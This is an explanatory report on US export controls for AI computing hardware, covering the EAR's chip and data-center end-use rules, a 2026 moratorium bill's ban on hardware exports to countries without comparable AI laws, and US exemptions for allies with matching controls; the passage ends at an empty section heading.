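# Export Controls on AI Computing Hardware: Comparable-Law Conditions and the End-Use Test for Data Centers

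## How export controls on computing hardware work

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. They cover weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022, the United States has applied such controls to the most powerful AI chips and the servers that contain them, chiefly to keep them from China. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centers to train and run AI models. The US government says it worries that China would use such models to design weapons and run mass surveillance.

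Congress set the framework for export controls in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In the Act's statement of policy (U.S. Code, 2020), Congress wrote that the government should use export controls only as far as necessary, and after considering their effect on the American economy. It accepted that one country's controls generally work less well on goods that buyers can easily find elsewhere. It also wanted the government to get other countries to adopt and enforce controls consistent with the American ones, a goal that predates any rule about AI chips.

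BIS has mostly written its chip controls as interim final rules, which take effect before public comment. Some companies have asked for more warning, but BIS (2023) replied that a six-month delay to its first chip rule would have given buyers in China time to acquire key manufacturing equipment and stockpile parts.

### Export, reexport and in-country transfer

The Act covers three kinds of movement. An export is the shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States in any manner, such as sending a server from California to a data center in Malaysia. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export. A chip designer in California who opens controlled design files for a colleague on a work visa has therefore made an export, even though the files stay in the country.

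A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, as when the Malaysian buyer resells the server to a company in Shenzhen. An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. The Malaysian buyer would make such a transfer if it sold the server to another firm in Malaysia, or if it kept the server in place but put it to a different use. The second kind of transfer, in which nothing moves, is important for data centers.

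### How a chip made in Taiwan falls under US law

Nvidia designs its H100, a widely used AI chip, in California, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. Suppose a batch of H100 servers goes from Taiwan to a data center in Johor, Malaysia, without entering the United States. US export law applies to the servers only if they are "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations), meaning that they fall within the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

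BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists the items that the regulations cover. These include everything inside the United States, even goods in transit between two foreign countries, and every item of US origin, wherever it is. The regulations also cover foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content or whose maker relied on certain American technology.

American technology is what brings in the H100, through the foreign direct product rule. BIS has several versions of this rule, and the one for advanced computing has two tests. The first is about the product. It must be one of the chips or computers that the EAR lists for control, and it must have an American technological parent. That can happen in two ways:

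- The item is the direct product of listed US technology or software, for instance controlled chip-design technology.
- The item comes from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment is itself the product of such technology. Testing machines count as essential equipment.

Chip factories outside the United States often meet this test. Many of the controlled chips come from foreign manufacturers that rely on US software, technology or tools, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

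The second test concerns the chip's destination. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* as they stood in November 2024, a foreign-made chip fell under US law if it was going to certain groups of countries, or to a company anywhere with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Malaysia was not in those groups, so the rule did not cover an H100 shipped directly from Taiwan to a Malaysian-owned data center. The current text covers items bound for "any location worldwide", so the destination test now excludes little. The worldwide scope dates from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a global licensing scheme that BIS never enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm alert, counts BIS's November 2026 decision to keep this scope while repealing most of the rest of the AI Diffusion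 Rule as a major development.

The de minimis rule covers foreign machines that contain some American parts. If a Japanese firm builds a server valued at $100,000 with $20,000 of controlled American parts, the American share is 20%. Parts are controlled, roughly, if they would need a license for that destination when shipped on their own. For most destinations the limit is 25%, so the server is not subject to the EAR. For a short list of heavily sanctioned countries, including Iran, the limit is 10%, so the same server is subject to the EAR. BIS has set no minimum for some goods, including those under the data center control of November 2026, which applies to covered American items however small a part of the foreign machine they make up.

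An item can be subject to the EAR and still not need a license, and most of the analysis is determining whether it needs one.

### Four questions about one shipment

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* begins with questions of fact about what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Any one of these facts can trigger a license requirement by itself. A fifth question, about conduct such as financing or freight forwarding for a weapons project, concerns people who facilitate a transaction. The example below applies the first four questions in turn to the H100s, assuming that the data center in Johor belongs to an American cloud company.

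The exporter looks for the product on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number. Advanced AI chips are in entry 3A090, and the computers that contain them are in 4A090. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are classified as EAR99. Exporters may classify their own goods or ask BIS to do it, but an exporter who makes an honest mistake must still get any required license.

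Entry 3A090 depends largely on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

The official formula counts multiply-accumulate steps, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and then doubles the count, because each step is two operations. Chip makers' datasheets normally count both operations already. For the H100 in its main data center version, Nvidia advertises about 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. The EAR uses the dense figure, which is half as large:

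1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Multiplying by bit length stops a designer from changing the result just by quoting a different precision. At 16 bits the H100 does about half as many operations per second as at 8 bits, 989 trillion, and 989 × 16 again gives about 15,800. That is more than three times the main threshold in 3A090, which is 4,800.

Whether an item needs a license can depend on its destination. Many entries on the list refer the exporter to a Country Chart, a table in which an X means that the item needs a license for that country. For advanced chips, BIS lists the countries in a separate provision. It added Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand on November 19, 2026, citing the risk of diversion, in which lawfully shipped chips end up with prohibited users. According to Morrison Foerster, the new requirement excludes qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States, as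 long as the supplier reports the transaction. The shipment to Johor can use this exclusion. If the buyer had been a Malaysian company, the H100s would have needed a license because of the destination alone.

**The end user.** BIS publishes lists of people and companies that exporters may not supply, or may supply only with a license. For AI chips it also looks at ownership. The most important country list is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. China here includes Hong Kong, and the chip rules name Macau separately. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these places needs a license for advanced chips wherever it operates. The data center in Johor would therefore need one if it belonged to a Chinese company, even though it is in Malaysia. In June 2026 another law firm, Crowell & Moring, told exporters to trace their customers'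 ultimate beneficial owners for this reason (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026).

**The end use.** So far the American company's shipment has needed no license. Now suppose that the company plans to rent most of the servers to a Chinese AI developer, which will use them over the internet from Beijing. The item, the country and the buyer are all as before. Since November 2026, though, the supplier needs a license if it knows that the chips will serve companies from D:5 countries or Macau in a data center that gives them more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, the equivalent of about 758 H100s. BIS (2026) announced the rule as a way to stop buyers from getting around the existing restrictions through "remote computing arrangements" in third countries. (The announcement refers to "super intelligence", or SI, which US agencies have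 used in place of "AI" since Executive Order 14434.)

The EAR's ten general prohibitions also distinguish between goods and activities. The first three control products, based on the item's classification on the Commerce Control List and the destination country. The other seven restrict activities, such as supplying a prohibited end user or end use, and apply to everything subject to the EAR unless BIS specifies otherwise. An end-use control can therefore, in principle, cover an unlisted power cable or cooling pump, but BIS limited the data center control to advanced computing items and related software and technology.

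### Licenses, review policies and exceptions

An exporter subject to a license requirement can still ship if BIS approves its application. BIS publishes a review policy so that applicants know what to expect. Under a presumption of denial, BIS will refuse unless the applicant gives an unusually good reason to approve. A presumption of approval works the other way. Case-by-case review begins with neither presumption.

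The license review policy often matters more than the license requirement. Under BIS's October 2023 rule, applications to send advanced chips to Macau or a D:5 country faced a presumption of denial, with case-by-case review for some items. Applications for the other countries on the license list had a presumption of approval. A company in the United Arab Emirates therefore needed a license but could expect to get one, unless it had a Chinese parent, which removed the presumption of approval. BIS can also change the review policy without changing the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, so exporters still needed a license but had a better chance of getting one.

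A license exception removes the need to apply for a license if the transaction meets the exception's terms. The 2023 rule created one, Notified Advanced Computing, for certain chips if the exporter first notifies BIS. Other exceptions depend on the country, and some favor countries with export controls of their own. Exceptions mostly apply to the product controls. They are generally unavailable for the prohibitions on activities, so if a shipment needs a license because of its end use, the exporter will usually have to apply for one.

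### Knowledge and future use

The end-use question depends on what the supplier knows. In the EAR, "knowledge" means actual knowledge or awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it from warning signs, or "red flags," that a company ignored. One of the agency's examples is a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. Others closely fit server sales: a buyer who declines routine installation, a freight forwarder listed as the final destination, or an order from a distributor when the final owner is unknown.

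Under BIS's guidance, a supplier may rely on what its customer says and has no duty to verify it, unless there is a red flag or the EAR expressly requires otherwise. A red flag creates a duty to inquire. The sale may proceed if the answers explain the red flag; otherwise, the supplier should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS. Companies may not deliberately avoid knowledge, for instance by telling salespeople to keep customers from discussing end use. What one employee knows can also count as the whole firm's knowledge. The guidance is stricter about ownership, since a supplier that knows its customer has an owner on one of BIS's restricted lists must find out how large the stake is.

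These controls work tolerably well when they depend on facts that already exist at the time of sale. The H100's TPP is fixed at 15,832, and anyone with a datasheet can check it. A buyer's headquarters may be hard to trace through layers of holding companies, but its location is already settled. The end use of a data center chip, however, lies mostly in the future. When the servers ship to Johor, the operator may not have signed its customers, and it can replace them later without moving any machines. Inspecting the hardware also reveals little about its use, since the same racks can serve a Malaysian bank one month and a Chinese AI laboratory the next.

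Under the EAR, the data center control applies to an export if the supplier has knowledge "at the time of the transaction". A supplier that asked sensible questions and got plausible answers has therefore complied, even if the operator changes its plans a year later. If the operator then begins to provide computing power above the threshold to Chinese companies, that change of use is itself an in-country transfer and needs a license. Morrison Foerster reads the rule as applying whether or not the company that has the chips took part in the original sale.

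So the duty passes from an exporter, whom BIS can usually locate and fine, to an operator who may be abroad and whose customer list BIS cannot see. BIS still has some leverage through the supplier. Another of the general prohibitions forbids anyone to proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, and BIS's guidance applies this to requests to service, install or upgrade equipment. An American firm that learns the servers in Johor are being used in violation of the rules may therefore have to stop maintaining them. But the firm has to find out first, and a customer who is breaking the rules has good reason not to tell it.

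## The 2026 moratorium bill: no AI hardware for countries without comparable laws

On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centers in the United States until Congress regulates AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, announced it with him and introduced a House version in June. Most of the public argument has been about the halt, which is in section 3. Section 4 would also forbid shipments of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to the ones Sanders wants Congress to pass. This section combines an end-use control with a comparable-law condition, a rule that allows trade only with countries whose laws resemble a stated model.

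### Section 4, clause by clause

The export ban in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers "semiconductors, integrated circuits, and products containing integrated circuits", with computers, networking equipment and data storage systems as examples. Unlike the EAR's controls on AI chips, the bill sets no performance threshold, so its hardware definition includes the H100, the network switch next to it and the circuit board that runs the cooling pump. Only the end-use test narrows this range of hardware.

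The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section* (2026), describes the bill as narrower than its text. It refers to "US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware", but the bill contains neither "US-origin" nor "advanced". If the bill became law, courts would apply its wording, not the summary's.

From the day of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce "shall prohibit" the export, reexport or in-country transfer of this hardware for certain end uses. The bill uses the Export Control Reform Act's definitions of those three terms. "Shall prohibit" is stronger than anything in the current chip rules because it would remove the option of granting a license, which BIS still has under those rules.

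The ban applies to movements "to or in" a country without comparable laws, and to shipments to "any person in" such a country. It is unclear what the second clause adds, but it may be meant to cover a company in Shenzhen that buys servers and installs them in a qualifying country. The clause depends on where the buyer is, not who owns it, so the company's subsidiary in the qualifying country could take delivery under this bill, although the EAR's headquarters test would still block the sale. The bill covers only hardware, so a foreign developer could keep renting computing power in existing U.S. data centers.

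The ban applies if the end use is in "an artificial intelligence data center" or "otherwise in the training or deployment of artificial intelligence models at scale". The second category would cover, for instance, training a large model on machines scattered across university laboratories.

The bill does not specify where either end use must take place, which may be an oversight. Suppose an American company sends chips to a factory in Mexico, which builds them into replacement servers for an existing data center in Texas. Read literally, the bill would ban this export because the chips are for use in an AI data center and Mexico lacks the required laws. The sponsors probably did not intend this.

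### The laws a foreign country would need

The model for comparison is a list in section 3(b)(1) of the laws that Congress would have to pass before construction could resume. It has three groups:

- The federal government must review and approve AI products before release, to ensure that they are safe and effective and do not threaten health, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers must benefit from the economic gains of AI. This includes policies to prevent job displacement and a guarantee that the big technology companies share their wealth with "the people of the United States".
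- New or upgraded AI data centers must not raise consumers' utility bills, harm the environment or worsen climate change. Affected communities must be able to approve or reject them, and no government may subsidize them. They must also create union jobs, with prevailing wages, apprenticeships and project labor agreements, which are contracts that set terms for a whole construction project.

The word "and" connects the three groups, so Congress would have to cover all of them. The blog post *Writers Keep Trashing Sanders's Data Center Bill*, which defends the bill, misreads the list as eight alternatives and concludes that passing any one of them would end the moratorium. The mistake probably comes from the phrase "1 or more laws", which only lets Congress choose between one large statute and several smaller ones. Congress would also have to end the moratorium expressly. A foreign government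 needs something comparable to the whole list, so a ban on data center subsidies alone would not be enough.

The United States has not yet enacted any of the model laws, so it would fail its own test. Commerce would have to compare existing foreign statutes with a description of future American ones, and that description consists mostly of results. For example, a law must "ensure" that data centers do not increase electricity bills, which is hard for any statute to guarantee. Another item, sharing technology companies' profits with the people of the United States, has no clear foreign equivalent. An Irish law sharing those profits with the Irish could be read as comparable or as the opposite.

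The condition also does not require other countries to pause data center construction. Section 4 refers only to the laws that would end the American moratorium. A country with all of those laws could buy American chips and build as fast as it liked, even while construction in the United States remained halted. Without a system for approving AI products, a country could not buy the chips even if it had stopped all data center construction.

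### What counts as an AI data center

The U.S. Senate text defines an "artificial intelligence data center" as the buildings and equipment on one site, or on connected sites under common ownership or control, that meet either of two tests. The first covers sites of any size that develop or operate AI models "at scale". The second covers sites that have a capacity of more than 20 megawatts and either use liquid cooling or can deliver 20 kilowatts to a single server rack, even if no AI model ever runs there.

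In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Nat Purser, a policy advocate at the nonprofit Public Knowledge, objects that the physical test is too broad. Purser notes that ordinary cloud and corporate data centers can have the same power and racks as AI data centers, and that AI made up only about a quarter of data center workloads in 2025. But it is easier for an inspector to check a site's power supply and cooling pipes than to find out what its customers are computing.

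But the definition may not apply to exports. It begins with "In this section", which means section 3. Section 4, which covers exports, has its own list of definitions, and "artificial intelligence data center" is not on it. A court might still apply the section 3 definition, because a phrase normally has the same meaning throughout a statute. Or it might read "in this section" literally and give the phrase its everyday meaning in section 4. The court's choice would determine whether the export restrictions cover some shipments.

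### What the text leaves open

The bill does not define "comparable" or "at scale". BIS set a number for its remote access rule in November, but the bill gives neither a number nor factors to weigh.

Unlike several other trade laws, the bill also appoints nobody to judge foreign laws. The Secretary must prohibit shipments to countries without comparable laws, but has no instruction to study foreign laws, publish a list or hear from the governments concerned. Commerce would presumably do this by regulation, but until it did, every exporter would have to guess which countries qualified. The vagueness also gives back some of the discretion that "shall prohibit" takes away, since a Secretary could accept the laws of most of Europe as comparable, or those of no country, depending on whether he or she liked the ban.

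The bill provides no licenses for exports to a country that fails the comparable-laws test, and no waivers for allies, emergencies or national security. The export ban also has no end date. Congress can end the construction moratorium by passing the required laws and a clause that terminates it, but the export ban would remain in force until Congress repealed it.

The bill prohibits shipments "for" an end use but, unlike the EAR, sets no standard for what a supplier must know. Section 3 lets the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas and inspect American data centers. Section 4 contains no investigative powers or penalties, even though it concerns data centers abroad, which are much harder to monitor.

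The bill neither amends the Export Control Reform Act nor directs Commerce to use it, so it is unclear whether the EAR's penalties, knowledge standard and limits on jurisdiction apply to the ban. For example, a Korean company might sell a data center in Busan a Korean memory drive with no significant American content. The drive meets the bill's definition of hardware because it contains integrated circuits. If the EAR's limits apply, the drive is outside US jurisdiction and the sale can go ahead. Otherwise, the bill would require the Secretary to prohibit a sale between two Korean companies.

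The narrower reading is more plausible. The borrowed definitions of export, reexport and in-country transfer apply to items subject to control under the 2018 Act, and American courts presume that a statute does not govern conduct abroad unless Congress makes clear that it does. The narrower reading still covers advanced chips like the H100, wherever they are made, because of the foreign direct product rule.

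### Three shipments

An American cloud company might order H100 servers for a 15-megawatt site in Ireland, to be used only for inference (running models that have already been trained). The site is below the physical test's 20-megawatt threshold, although a connected 10-megawatt site next door would count toward the total if the company owned it, and would bring the total over the threshold. The use test could still block the shipment, because it has no minimum size and includes the operation of models. The outcome depends on what "at scale" means. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so with an allowance for cooling, 15 megawatts would run roughly 1,100 servers, or about 9,000 chips. That is about 12 times the BIS threshold for remote access, and any sensible meaning of "at scale" would probably include it. The servers could therefore be exported only if Irish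 law is comparable, and Ireland has no general system for approving AI products before release, let alone the rest of the list.

The next buyer, a Japanese research institute, wants processors for a liquid-cooled, 25-megawatt supercomputer that will simulate the climate using conventional physics and no AI models. If the section 3 definition does not carry over to section 4, the sale is lawful regardless of Japanese law, because nobody would ordinarily call this machine an AI data center. If the definition does carry over, the machine's power and liquid cooling make it an AI data center, and the shipment is for a forbidden use unless Japan qualifies as a country with comparable laws. Japan does not qualify. Its 2025 AI law promotes research, relies largely on voluntary cooperation, and does not require approval of products before release. Japan would also have to stop subsidizing AI data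 centers, a category that would include its own public supercomputers.

The ban can also cover a sale of 40 used servers from one Malaysian company to another, even if the servers arrived years before the bill became law, no American takes part, and the machines travel only a few miles. The sale changes the end user, which makes it an in-country transfer, and the ban applies to transfers from the date of enactment onward. If the buyer is a bank that will use the servers for payroll in a small computer room, the sale is allowed. It is forbidden if the buyer rents out computing power for AI, however small the shipment, because "at scale" describes the whole data center. The ban applies only if the servers are within US jurisdiction. H100s would be, but older machines with ordinary chips and few American parts might not. In practice, the seller may never have heard of the bill, and Commerce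 would be unlikely to learn of the sale.

### The EU AI Act and China's filing rules

The European Union has the most extensive AI statute of any American ally, so it is a fair test of whether friendly countries could qualify. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Providers must show that these systems meet the requirements before putting them on the market, but most providers do the assessment themselves. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and notify the European Commission, but they do not need its approval to release a model. Even with all its duties in force, the Act would fall short of government review and approval of AI products.

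Europe does worse on the bill's other conditions. The AI Act gives workers some protections, including notice when an employer introduces a high-risk system, but it does not prevent job displacement or redistribute AI companies' wealth. Other EU rules make larger data centers report their energy use, but they do not give local communities a veto or require union labor. The EU also puts public money into AI computing centers, which the bill's model laws would forbid.

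China's rules look much more like product approval before release than the EU's do. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities before offering those services to the public. In practice, regulators test the models, and companies wait for them to finish before launching a chatbot. The purpose is different, however, since the reviewers are largely concerned with political content, and the rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally.

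China would fail the other two groups of conditions. Its only legal trade unions belong to a federation under Communist Party control, local governments subsidize data centers, and residents have no right to reject one. But if Commerce read "comparable" loosely and let a strong match on AI safety make up for weaknesses on labor and the environment, China might have a better claim than Ireland, a result policymakers surely do not intend.

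### Would a pause at home move data centers abroad?

The sponsors included section 4 to address the objection that under any national pause, companies would build the same data centers elsewhere. Demand for computing power does not fall because one country stops issuing permits. Many countries can supply the land, electricity, cooling and fiber that a data center needs, but not the chips.

There is some evidence that a moratorium moves data center construction elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centers between 2019 and 2022, but Purser notes in Asterisk that construction in the region continued, with Microsoft, Google and Amazon committing billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. The Gulf states are also eager to host data centers, and Middle Eastern capacity is projected to rise from 1 to 3.3 gigawatts in five years. Purser expects that under an American moratorium,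 projects would go to places with weaker environmental standards and the United States would lose the leverage of having data centers on its own soil. Projects can also relocate within a country. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* supports a national pause partly because a local one can push a project into the next district, where it affects the same people's air and water.

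The Singapore case is some evidence of relocation, but it does not show how much of the building in Malaysia would have happened anyway, since Malaysia also had cheaper land and power. Singapore is also a city-state with large neighbors. The United States is a much bigger market, and a lot of its demand would be expensive or slow to serve from another continent. Some relocation seems very likely, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

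Section 4 restricts exports of AI computing hardware, the one input that other countries cannot easily replace. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) predicted that a moratorium would drive American companies to invest abroad, and mentioned the Nordic countries as places where they are already building. Under this bill, companies could still construct data centers there but could not lawfully equip them with Nvidia chips, because no Nordic country has the full set of laws the bill requires. The bill's defenders are right on this point, and critics who predict simple offshoring have overlooked Section 4.

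The ban works against relocation only because it applies to nearly every country. Even so, hardware already abroad could stay in use, and foreign companies could turn to chips outside US jurisdiction. China's experience under the existing controls offers the best evidence of how good those substitutes are.

### The sponsors' larger argument, and its critics

Sanders also presents the export ban as a way to slow AI everywhere. His office wrote in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the ban would "stop a global race" to eliminate jobs or build a catastrophic AI. To support this, the announcement quotes heads of leading AI laboratories. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. A month later, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was "absolutely in favor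 of trying" to slow down if other countries did. If each laboratory keeps going only because the others do, a rule that slows all of them could bring about the slowdown they say they would support.

Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the bill, finds it strange that Sanders calls technology billionaires self-interested and untrustworthy, then uses their warnings to justify the bill (*The Sanders-AOC Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Add Up*, 2026). The two positions are largely consistent, because a warning about one's own product goes against the speaker's interest and is therefore more believable than an advertisement for it.

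Hassabis and Amodei would slow down if others did, but section 4 would make American hardware scarce for those others rather than get them to agree to slow down. It would affect a laboratory in France much more than one in China that can get Chinese chips. When a reporter asked about China at the March press conference, Sanders replied that "in a sane world" American and Chinese leaders would sit down together to avoid disaster, Fox News reported. That may well be the right goal, but section 4 would be an awkward way to pursue it. A president could not offer to lift the ban in return for a Chinese pause, because the bill has no waiver. A treaty in which both countries agreed to stop training dangerous models would not end the ban either, unless China also passed laws on wealth sharing, subsidies and union labor.

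Many opponents focus on the rivalry with China. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that a moratorium "would be idiocy" and that China would simply move quicker, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, called the idea "China First". These remarks address the construction freeze and leave out that the bill is stricter on chip sales to China than current policy. Since January 2026, BIS has considered some chips for China case by case, but the bill would ban them outright when they are for AI at scale. Still, China could gain ground even without access to Nvidia, because it has its own chipmakers and could keep building while American companies could neither expand at home nor equip new sites abroad.

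The bill's effect on allies is a bigger problem. Ireland, Japan and apparently every other country would fail the bill's test on the day of enactment, because none has all the required laws. American chip companies would lose nearly all their foreign data center customers at once. A comparable-law condition normally gives other governments a reason to change their laws, but it works best when the changes are ones they might accept. A British government might accept safety reviews of AI models in return for chips, but it seems much less likely to adopt American-style project labor agreements to get them.

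Purser makes a version of this argument in Asterisk, saying that American control over advanced chips is real but eroding, and that long-lasting controls encourage other countries to develop their own supply. Purser would use this leverage only for AI safety, not to press a collection of domestic priorities on "unwilling partners."

A commenter at Asterisk thought this missed the strongest case for the bill. The commenter argued that American leverage is shrinking whatever Washington does, because China is already trying as hard as it can to catch up, and that the bill, with its chip controls, is the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office has proposed. The commenter also noted that the sponsors' summary lists AI safety and existential risk first among the protections the bill would require of other countries. Purser agreed that American leverage is shrinking and that the bill would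 slow AI at least marginally if it could pass, but asked again why anyone would use that leverage to seek labor and environmental protections.

Purser's argument about the design of section 4 is stronger than the reader's. The summary may put safety first, but the bill makes every item compulsory, which could turn away a government willing to adopt only the safety laws. The reader's point works better as a defense of export conditions in general, because there is less reason to save the leverage if it is going to disappear anyway. A narrower bill could make chip sales depend only on foreign laws requiring safety review before release, with an official to judge those laws and time for allies to pass them. This would address many of Purser's objections while keeping most of what the reader likes.

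### Progress and prospects

Neither version has got past its first committees. The Senate sent S. 4214 to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day Sanders introduced it, and as of August, PolicySoup's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed no hearings or amendments. The House bill is with the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees. It started with nine cosponsors and later had 14, all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). The Associated Press considered the proposal unlikely to advance in either chamber when it first appeared. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (Daly, 2026) reported that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea.

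The November 2026 elections improved the bill's chances. Democrats won both chambers, and voters in ten states backed some form of restriction in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers. On November 17, several House Democrats demanded a national moratorium at a press conference outside the Capitol. They included Jim McGovern, an original cosponsor and the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which largely controls what reaches the House floor, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on Energy and Commerce, has supported a national moratorium since June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Both men are in line to lead their committees in January. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, also called for a moratorium after his party's losses, according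 to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

The current bill will expire when this Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that a similar proposal was likely but that its momentum was unclear (Edwards, 2026, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*). A reintroduced bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override his veto. His administration promotes data center construction, and passage before 2029 looks improbable.

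Milder measures have more support. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debate on a broad infrastructure bill with a provision that would make data center developers pay for the power and grid upgrades they need (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*). Other proposals would charge the largest data centers for grid costs or keep new ones off the public grid. These provisions concern electricity and would not restrict chip exports, and Hawley called for a pause in construction. If Congress passes a moratorium built from these proposals, the law could easily omit section 4, which would leave American companies free to take their chips and build abroad.

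## Exemptions for countries with matching export controls

US export controls already include comparable-law conditions, though narrower ones than the condition in the moratorium bill. The foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad, so a Japanese company selling a machine to China may need one license from Tokyo and another from Washington. Allied governments dislike this, and the second license achieves little if the first is just as hard to get. The United States therefore often drops its own requirement for countries that restrict the same trade.

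### Russia and Belarus

When Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, BIS announced license requirements for a wide range of technology going to Russia, and it added Belarus a week later. New foreign direct product rules extended the requirements to goods made abroad. BIS also published a list of countries whose exporters would not need a US license for those foreign-made goods. To be listed, a country had to have adopted "substantially similar" controls or committed to doing so, and BIS decided what was similar enough. The first list had 32 countries: the 27 EU members plus Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

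South Korea was left off the list because it had not yet announced its own controls, and its phone and car makers might have had to apply to Washington for licenses. On February 28 the South Korean government said it would block exports of strategic goods to Russia, and within days the United States agreed to add the country to the list. This is one of the clearest cases of an exemption changing a government's policy. But the change was easy for South Korea to make, since Russia bought less than 2% of its exports and the government had already condemned the invasion.

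### Two exemptions that help buyers

The Russia list benefits a country's exporters, while two exemptions from 2024 let its buyers get American goods without a license. In that respect, the exemptions are closer to the moratorium bill.

In September 2024, BIS put new controls on quantum computers, some chipmaking equipment and a few other advanced technologies. Governments normally agree on such controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement, but it works by consensus and Russia is a member. The United States and like-minded countries had therefore coordinated outside it. BIS paired the new controls with License Exception Implemented Export Controls, which lets an American exporter ship one of the items to a country that has put an equivalent control on it. BIS compares controls item by item and publishes the results in a table on its website, so a country can qualify for quantum computers but not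 for a chipmaking tool, and BIS can add a country without writing a new rule.

The State Department runs a separate system for arms exports. In December 2023, Congress told the president to determine whether Australia and the United Kingdom, the American partners in the AUKUS defense pact, had export controls comparable to those of the United States, and whether they gave American exporters a comparable exemption. The State Department was not ready to make that finding in April 2024, but made it for both countries in August. Since that September, approved companies and agencies in the three countries have been able to trade most defense goods without licenses, though a list of technologies is excluded.

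This test was the most demanding because the State Department had to compare whole systems of export control. Australia rewrote its defense trade law to meet the test, making it a crime to pass controlled technology to many foreigners inside Australia without a permit. The process took about eight months, even with two of America's closest allies.

### A chipmaking tool on its way to China

By December 2024, BIS had found that Chinese companies it considered a security concern were still buying foreign-made chipmaking tools that depended on American technology. It responded with two foreign direct product rules. One covers the most advanced tools if they are going to Macau or a D:5 country such as China. The other covers a wider range of tools, but only in deals that involve certain companies on BIS's restricted lists.

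Both rules largely exempt a list of countries that includes Japan and the Netherlands. BIS explained that these governments belong to international export control groups and "have the authority to control key SME [semiconductor manufacturing equipment] items of concern." That condition is easy to meet, because a government can have the authority to stop a sale and never use it. Exporters in countries off the list, such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, are exempt from the rule on advanced tools only if their country has implemented equivalent controls.

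Suppose ASML, a Dutch company, sells a chip factory in Shanghai an advanced lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. The machine contains many chips, and BIS presumes that every chip was made with at least one American tool. So the machine falls under US jurisdiction even if none of its parts came from the United States. Shipping it to China would normally require a US license, but ASML is exempt because it ships from the Netherlands and has no Chinese parent. It still needs a Dutch license, and the Dutch government can refuse, as it has for ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Tokyo Electron, a Japanese toolmaker, would be in the same position if it shipped an advanced tool from Japan.

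This exemption depends on where the shipper is. If an ASML subsidiary in Singapore sent the same machine from there, it would need a US license unless Singapore had equivalent controls. The exemption also covers only foreign-made machines, so a Dutch dealer could not use it to resell an American one.

Under the second rule, whether a shipment needs a US license also depends on where the shipper is headquartered. A Japanese company can send less advanced tools from Japan to one of the listed Chinese companies without a license. If it ships from Malaysia, it needs a license for one category of tools. A Malaysian company shipping from Malaysia needs a license for several more categories.

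The exemptions also weaken the second rule for companies without them. If an exempt foreign tool does the same job, BIS will by default review a license application case by case. A South Korean firm that needs a license could therefore argue that its Japanese competitor will fill the order if BIS refuses.

### What Japan and the Netherlands did

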